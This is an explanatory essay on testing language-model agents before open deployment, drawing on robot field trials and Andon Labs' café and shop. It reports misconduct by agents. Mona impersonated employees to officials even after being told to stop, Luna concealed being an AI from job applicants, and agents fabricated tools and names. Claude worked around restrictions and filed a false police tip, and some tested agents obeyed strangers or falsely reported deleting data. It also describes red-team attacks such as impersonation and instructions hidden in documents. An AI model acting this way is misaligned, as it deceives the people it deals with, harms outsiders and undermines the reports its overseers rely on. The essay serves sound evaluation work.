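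According to Stan, Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Several headlines in August 2026 announced that Luna had fired the worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit, and Luna then recommended dismissal. Petersson, the company's co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

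Someone online asked for logs separating human from AI decisions. In response, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, reports that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consulted people when tools broke or the strategy was unclear. But a count of decisions gives an order of greeting cards the same weight as a dismissal, so it doesn't show how much of the work was Luna's. In Seoul, too, the robots drove most of the way themselves, and the operators took over for the difficult parts.

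### The Andon café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. The café was managed by an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, and human baristas made the coffee. Mona analysed the lease, set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. No robot in a museum or a mall did anything as substantial.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises a post by Andon Labs, reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the total includes both deals, they made up over a quarter of it. The café was still spending far more than it earned.

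| When | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Gemini | 44,000 kronor in takings |
| By about May 12 | Gemini | Over $5,700 in sales; less than $5,000 left of $21,000 |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 |
| November | Not stated | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The May figures come from an Associated Press report carried by PBS as *The barista is human*, and the June figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The two reports differ on the starting budget, since 300,000 kronor was about $28,000. Some of the early spending went on setup, as in any new café, but by November setup costs no longer explained the lack of profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

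Ten purchases a day is probably partly a novelty effect. In Stockton, people also stopped coming because the service was poor, and that may be true in Stockholm as well. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any.

The agent, Mona, was worst at ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh tomatoes. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame". Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders elsewhere. One of these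 arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in for it on his day off.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a likely reason that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gave the Associated Press. Once an old order drops out of Mona's context window, the agent has no record of it and may order the same thing again. This explains the gloves better than the eggs, because avoiding the mistake with the eggs required knowledge of the kitchen.

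The closest robot counterpart is Lindsey losing track of its position in the museum, but Lindsey's software could detect the problem and request help. An agent that has lost the record of an order does not detect the loss, so it orders more gloves without asking anyone.

The switch to GPT-5.5 changed the agent's habits. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, found that it now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. This could be the kind of checking that helped Claudius, but the café had no cinnamon buns to sell.

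### Made-up facts and borrowed names

Language models can also produce false statements that nobody wrote in advance. Most robots in the earlier field studies could only pick from prepared replies. Those replies were sometimes wrong, as when the Directions Robot gave directions to a real room but not the right one.

Axelsson and colleagues describe a robot built for public transport, whose team wanted a language model to answer passengers' unexpected questions because the hidden operator took too long to type replies. In early testing, when the team asked the robot why it was in the vehicle, it made up details about the experiment. When they asked who was running the experiment, it gave plausible names and email addresses for researchers who did not exist. It also volunteered research questions that were not in its instructions.

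The team told the model not to invent details about the experiment, but they could not write rules for questions they had not foreseen, and those were the questions the model was there to answer. They went back to having the operator type and accepted the delays. Testing caught the problem before any passenger could write to a non-existent researcher, because the testers knew the true answers and a passenger would not have.

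Andon Labs found the same behavior in its vending-machine agents in 2025. An agent running on GPT-5 described a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, including its name and inputs, and continued to claim the tool existed after an employee said it didn't. Another, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, said a pricing team made sure prices were fair. When asked for the team members' names, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, then gave four invented ones. In nearly all the cases the company found, the agent had made something up to please a customer.

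In Stockholm, Mona posed as Andon Labs employees to get faster replies from officials. It signed emails to the city's alcohol licensing department with one employee's name and, after the company told it to stop, used a different colleague's name. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna, in San Francisco, chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that this would put them off.

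In Seoul, people hid the operators to make the robots look more independent than they were. The agents Mona and Luna gave the opposite impression, that a person was doing the work. Nothing in the robot deployments corresponds to an agent choosing for itself to give a misleading impression.

### Can humans do much better?

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the Anthropic vending machine was doing so well that it had become slightly boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He was talking about the vending machine, though people have quoted him as if he meant all of Andon Labs' businesses. In the same conversation, he said that agents did best in simple operations and that the café and the shop were messier.

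The later results fit that distinction. The shop and the café were still losing money in September and November. A vending machine sells a short list of products to people who already work in the building, while running a café involves fresh food, a landlord, baristas and city officials. The losses may not be the agents' fault, since many new cafés fail under human managers and neither business was compared with a similar one run by a person. Developers have also released stronger models than the ones named in these trials, so an agent opening a café today might do considerably better.

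Vendo's trial at Fortune suggests one difficulty of serving more customers. When dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. In a log of completed orders, this would look like a success. Vendo's mistake was in its notes, so it was harder to notice than Robovie's failure to cope with a crowd of schoolchildren, which everyone in the corridor could see.

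### People who never chose to use an agent

Some of the problems in Stockholm affected outsiders. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that these people had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. This would interfere with Andon Labs' aim of learning what agents do when nobody approves each step, but Andon Labs can learn this from drafts, as it did from the email to MIT that was never sent.

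The pedestrians in Seoul had not agreed to step aside for delivery robots either, but they were at least on the same pavement as the robots. A software agent can bother someone in another city who doesn't know it exists.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken several unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. Fortune's *After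 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

These were not open deployments, because no outside user had asked for anything. Testing an agent with live internet access can therefore also affect people outside the test.

In most of the cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Robots in public places usually stop. A blocked delivery robot, for example, waits, which makes it easy to obstruct but also limits the harm it can do to strangers. An agent that tries to get around every obstacle is harder to obstruct and may do more harm.

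### From hundreds of users to millions

The shops and vending machines are small deployments compared with the agents now on general release. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September for its more expensive subscriptions, and opened them on December 2 to people paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request each time.

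Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong for one user in 10,000. Andon Labs' vending machines had been used by about 500 people by August 2025, so the chance of seeing it even once would have been about 5%. With 10 million users, it would happen about 1,000 times. Andon Labs could also read almost every customer's messages, which is impossible with millions of users.

Ten million accounts may overstate the number of regular users, because many people probably opened one out of curiosity, like the Stockton residents who had one free coffee and never came back. Those residents left nothing running when they lost interest, but someone who tries Dots once and forgets about it may leave an agent connected to their email.

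## How should a language-model agent be tested before open deployment?

Robot field trials are a useful guide to testing agents only where robots and agents fail for similar reasons. Many of the robots' problems came from the people around them, and agents deal with the same kinds of people. Other problems came from wheels, motors and batteries, which agents do not have.

### What carries over from robots

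A personal agent on general release, like a robot in a lobby, serves people its developer did not choose. Some need the service, while others are curious, bored or hoping to get something for free. The agent often cannot identify who is typing, and people may fix its mistakes without telling anyone.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these problems appeared within two weeks in a test of six language-model agents. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers used them and tried to break them. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or fell for someone posing as the owner. These agents had no bodies and still had the same trouble with strangers as the robots, which supports the comparison better than a general resemblance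 would. Because the study encouraged its testers to look for weaknesses, it does not show how often ordinary users would cause such trouble.

The robot studies provide a list of situations to test, but developers have to measure for themselves how common each one is for their agents. For example, groups placed 46% of the orders at RoboCafé, but that figure does not show how often two people share an email agent. The robots' failure rates do not apply to language-model agents either, nor do physical problems such as collisions, carpets and worn drive shafts.

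Physical presence also gave the robots some protection. The man in Denver had to drive up to each Waymo to throw an egg at it, and anyone nearby could see him. Someone can attack an agent from another country and write a program that sends it thousands of messages a day.

Copies of an agent also share their faults. The three robots in the Berlin museum had the same drive shaft, but it wore out first on the one that moved most. If a forged letter fools one copy of an agent, it will probably fool every copy that has the same model and instructions, and on the same day. A repair can reach all the copies just as quickly, an advantage that robot engineers never had.

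The third difference is that developers replace the models behind agents every few months. The log of the museum guide Lindsey covers almost four years of one robot in one building. An agent's log of that length would cover many models, and results from the early models might not apply to the later ones.

### Which requests belong in the test?

A test score depends on what the testers ask for. The Directions Robot averaged 6.5 with people who needed directions but 4.5 with everyone who turned up. A developer should score each kind of request separately and weight the scores by how common each kind is likely to be. Nobody knows the exact mix before release, but logs from a similar product or a small early trial can give a rough estimate. Reporting the overall score for several plausible mixes shows how much it depends on that estimate.

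Rare but dangerous requests need a separate score, because failures on them barely change an average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average safety score.

The test should also include requests the agent was not built for and input that nobody meant as a request. The Directions Robot started 13% of its interactions by mistake, and the room assistant in the Japanese robot hotel mistook a guest's snoring for a command. An agent that works with text might similarly receive a message typed into the wrong chat, half a sentence sent too early, or an email in its owner's inbox that was meant for someone else. It is often best for the agent to do nothing or ask in these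 cases, so a test in which every item has a task to finish would not reveal whether the agent acts too readily.

### Simulated customers are too easy

Developers can't recruit hundreds of people for every test, so they often have a second language model play the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The second model gets a short description of the customer and what they want, such as returning a water bottle. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and change the right entries in a database.

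Newer tests still simulate the customer. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools, as someone would when following instructions from technical support. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers several kinds of service and also has a language model play the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models stand in for human users. They compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer across τ-bench's 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

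That is a robustness gap of up to 14 percentage points for the same agent on the same tasks, and the customers' behaviour probably explains much of it. Robot researchers have rarely been able to measure such a gap. The figures below compare people with GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
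| were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once, including order numbers, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return. The simulated customers rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. In a small experiment, telling a model how real customers behave made it more realistic in some ways but less realistic overall.

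The gap could be even larger with real customers. The 451 people were paid to act out a problem they did not have, so they had less reason to get angry or give up.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers can give an average success rate close to the one with real people while underestimating success on some tasks and overestimating it on others. They chose 18 of the shop tasks so that GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded half the time with simulated customers. With people in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. But it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance may explain part of the difference on the hardest tasks, because the researchers picked them for the agent's five failures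 in a row, which can happen by bad luck.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests with colleagues from the same office could easily miss this difference.

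Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller part with people that covers every kind of service and includes both easy and hard tasks. If the agent that does best in simulation doesn't also do best with people, the simulated ranking is not a good basis for choosing an agent. This is a sensible compromise, but it still tests the agent with one cooperative person at a time.

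### Groups, strangers and people who want something

RoboCafé treated everything it heard as coming from the customer who had placed the order. An agent in a work chat or on a family's shared account can make the same mistake. Testers should therefore give it conflicting instructions from two people, write to it from an account with the owner's name but a different address, and ask it for somebody else's private details.

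Testers should record how often the agent ignores its real owner and how often it obeys a stranger. RoboCafé failed to recognise returning customers 24 times and mistook one person for another only once. For a coffee robot, that is a reasonable balance. If an agent can spend its owner's money, one false match may do more harm than 24 unnecessary questions. A displayed name is weak evidence of who someone is, so the developer could require the owner to confirm large payments in a separate app. Testers should then try to bypass that check too.

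Testers also need a reason to try hard. Anthropic's employees had largely stopped tricking the shopkeeping agent Claudius by the time Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into bankruptcy. Each round of tests should therefore include new people, and the developer could let them keep whatever they persuade the agent to give them, up to a limit. Some testers should use software to send many messages, since real attackers can.

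In *Agents of Chaos*, testers tried impersonation, social pressure, wasting the agents' computing resources and hiding instructions in documents. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong, as well as attempts that failed, including one to get an agent to help fake the sender of an email. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but eleven cases chosen from two weeks of attacks don't establish a failure rate. A developer therefore needs motivated testers to find weaknesses and ordinary users to show how often those weaknesses matter.

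### Counting help and checking results

Anyone who helps the agent during a test should record what they did, how long it took and whether the agent had asked for help. The developer can then report unaided successes separately from cases where someone helped, as robot operators should. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often got stuck during setup. People installed missing software by hand, noticed that scheduled jobs had not run and restarted them. A summary of what the agents eventually did would leave out this help.

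Testers who help an agent too early won't see whether it could have succeeded by itself. Customers of the drinks robot in the university hallway stepped in to correct mistakes that it would have corrected by itself. One agent that Shapira and colleagues tested took hours to work out how to set up an email service, but it did so without help. Testers should agree beforehand how long to wait, and step in sooner only to prevent harm.

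Testers should also check what the agent did without relying on its own logs or reports. RoboCafé's log recorded replies that nobody could hear, and Vendo, the agent that ordered supplies for a conference, recorded purchases it had not made. In *Agents of Chaos*, some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret and did not properly check that the information was gone. Testers can find such problems by opening the mailbox, reading the bank statement or phoning the supplier.

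τ-bench does a version of this automatically. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct result, and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, for example by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

The human customers often disagreed with this automatic check. Zhou and colleagues report that customers considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers were not always right, since they could not see the database and might have been satisfied with a return that never went through. The check can also be wrong, because it may reject a reasonable solution the test's designers had not thought of. A developer should report both the check's results and the customers' judgments, and look closely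 at the conversations where they disagree.

### What does a run of successes prove?

If an agent completes each task with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all k tasks with probability p^k. RoboCafé received 148 orders, which is a realistic size for a small trial. An agent that succeeds on 97% of orders would have about a 1% chance (0.97^148) of completing all 148 without a fault.

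| Success rate per order | Expected failures in 148 orders | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.4 | 1% |
| 99% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 86% |

To have an even chance of completing all 148 orders without a failure, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per order. Failures often cluster, because a broken tool or a lost record can disrupt work for a whole afternoon. This makes a faultless run somewhat more likely than the formula predicts, but it also means that more orders fail on bad days.

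In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, a measure of agents' consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k tries, averaged over all the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the one version that works, but not a customer, who gets only one try.

If a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

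pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

For example, suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 210 ways to choose four runs, 70 contain only successes, so pass^4 is one-third. Since only two runs failed, any four must include a success, so pass@4 is 100%.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task on all eight tries, was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The real figure was higher because the agent could do some tasks nearly every time. This matters because a developer can repair or remove a task that the agent nearly always fails, but cannot predict failures that occur at random on any task.

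GPT-4o is now an old model, but the best current models also do worse when they have to succeed repeatedly rather than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the different versions. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, which shows that they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

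These percentages do not predict how often an agent will fail at work. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only agent might do better. But each question needs only one answer, while an agent may take dozens of steps and could go wrong at any of them.

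### What does a trial without incidents prove?

A developer may care more about serious incidents, such as a payment to the wrong person, than about small mistakes. If the true rate of serious incidents is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. When none are seen, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. For small q, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−nq), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

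A developer who sees no serious incident in 148 conversations has fairly good evidence that such incidents occur in less than about 2% of conversations, but that bound is far too loose for a product with millions of users. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations without an incident.

Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers notice every incident. RoboCafé's 148 orders came from 108 customers, and one group of friends placed five of them. Treating each customer as one trial raises the bound from about 2% to 2.8%. If the testers notice only half of all incidents, the bound for 148 trials doubles to about 4%.

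Distribution shift is a bigger problem for both calculations, because they apply only to use that resembles the test. Suppose the agent succeeds at 97% of ordinary requests, but a fifth of real requests are unfamiliar and it succeeds at only 70% of those. Its overall success rate falls to 91.6%, and the expected number of failures in 148 orders rises from 4.4 to 12.4.

The bound on serious incidents can be even further off. Suppose none of the 148 test customers produces a forged document, but one in 20 real customers does, and the forgery works every time. The true rate is then 5%, more than twice the upper bound. Running a million more conversations with honest customers would lower the bound but not correct it. The rate can also jump after release if someone posts a trick online and people try it on every copy of the agent.

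### Opening the agent in stages

Since no test reproduces real use exactly, a developer should let real users in gradually. Pineda and colleagues report that RoboCafé held a three-day public pilot in the week before its main run. The pilot was a good idea, but the team still lost three days to set-up mistakes, and the loudspeaker problem appeared only in the third week.

The numbers of conversations in this example are invented, and the other two columns follow from the formula above.

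| Stage | Conversations | Upper bound if no serious incident occurs | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 150 | 2% | 14% |
| Limited release | 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| Wider release | 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% |

A pilot of this size would probably miss a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, but the limited release would probably reveal it. At each stage, the developer should choose users at random from those who will eventually get the agent. Volunteers, like participants in a laboratory study, are likely to be more patient and better with technology than other users.

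The agent's powers can grow in stages too. At first it might only draft emails for a person to approve, then send them to its owner's colleagues, and later write to strangers or spend small sums. Review at the drafting stage stopped one Andon Labs agent's email to MIT.

Before each stage begins, the developer should write down what will end it. This might be one payment to the wrong person, or a week in which staff had to rescue more than 5% of tasks. A written rule makes it harder to explain away an incident a few days before launch. The rule is useful only if someone notices the incident, so the developer should also set a limit on how long problems can go undetected. The false police tip that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 went undetected and unreported for two months.

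Staff also need to know what to do when the rule applies. A researcher who worked on Liang and colleagues' robot checklist gave the robot's caretakers a short written troubleshooting guide so that they could fix simple problems without the researcher there. A guide for an agent should explain how to shut it down, how to cut off its access to email and bank accounts, and how to reach the people it has affected. Unplugging a robot stops it completely, but orders and messages that an agent has already sent may still go through after it is shut down.

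The developer should rerun the tests whenever the model changes. Strictly speaking, the count of conversations without an incident goes back to zero, although results from a similar model are still some evidence. Rabanser and colleagues suggest some inexpensive checks that software can repeat each time, such as rewording a request ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"), reordering the fields in a database, and making a tool time out to see whether the agent recovers.

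Developers should keep the simulated customer the same when they compare agents. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who upgraded both at once might think the agent had improved when the simulated customer had only become more helpful.

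### Objections to field trials

A field trial exposes the public to a system that may harm them, but the alternative is usually to release the agent without a trial, which exposes more people to the same faults. Developers can also limit the agent's spending, recruit willing users and have a person approve messages to outsiders. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on isolated computers with a private chat server. The case against a field trial is much stronger when a developer cannot detect what its agent does to outsiders, and the agent should then stay in a closed test, even though closed tests reveal less.

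A slow field trial can still be useful. If it takes three months, the developer may replace the model before it ends, but much of what the trial reveals is about the users. Switching models will not much change the share of users who come in groups, haggle or ask for something unrelated, although a more capable agent will attract some new kinds of request. Developers can also turn the failures that the trial uncovers into automatic tests, which take hours to run on the next model.

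Faults that build up over time are harder to test quickly. Luna, the agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. A developer could give a new model several months of records from an old deployment and see whether it finds such a policy when needed. This would save a lot of time but would not show how customers and staff adapt to the new model. The developer has to keep watching after release to learn that.

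The most serious objection is that better models will make the old failures irrelevant, and some of those failures have already disappeared. Nobody building a robot today would accept the speech recognition that the Directions Robot had in 2014, and Anthropic's vending machine eventually ran much more smoothly than it did at first. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently was 80.1 percentage points for the least consistent model and 7.6 for the most consistent.

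Reliability has not always improved as much as ability, however. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The newest models are stronger and may have broken this pattern, but the 86% average in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that even the best of them are not yet fully reliable.

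Some failures also have little to do with ability. However capable a model is, it cannot verify a user's identity from a typed name, and it cannot detect that someone has turned off a loudspeaker unless it has a way to check. Developers give better models harder jobs, too. When Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a café, new kinds of failure appeared.

The old failures are therefore worth keeping as tests, even if a new model will probably pass most of them. Rerunning them takes little effort, and a developer can drop the ones that several models in a row have passed. If the developer drops them all on the assumption that the new model is better, users will have to find out whether it is.
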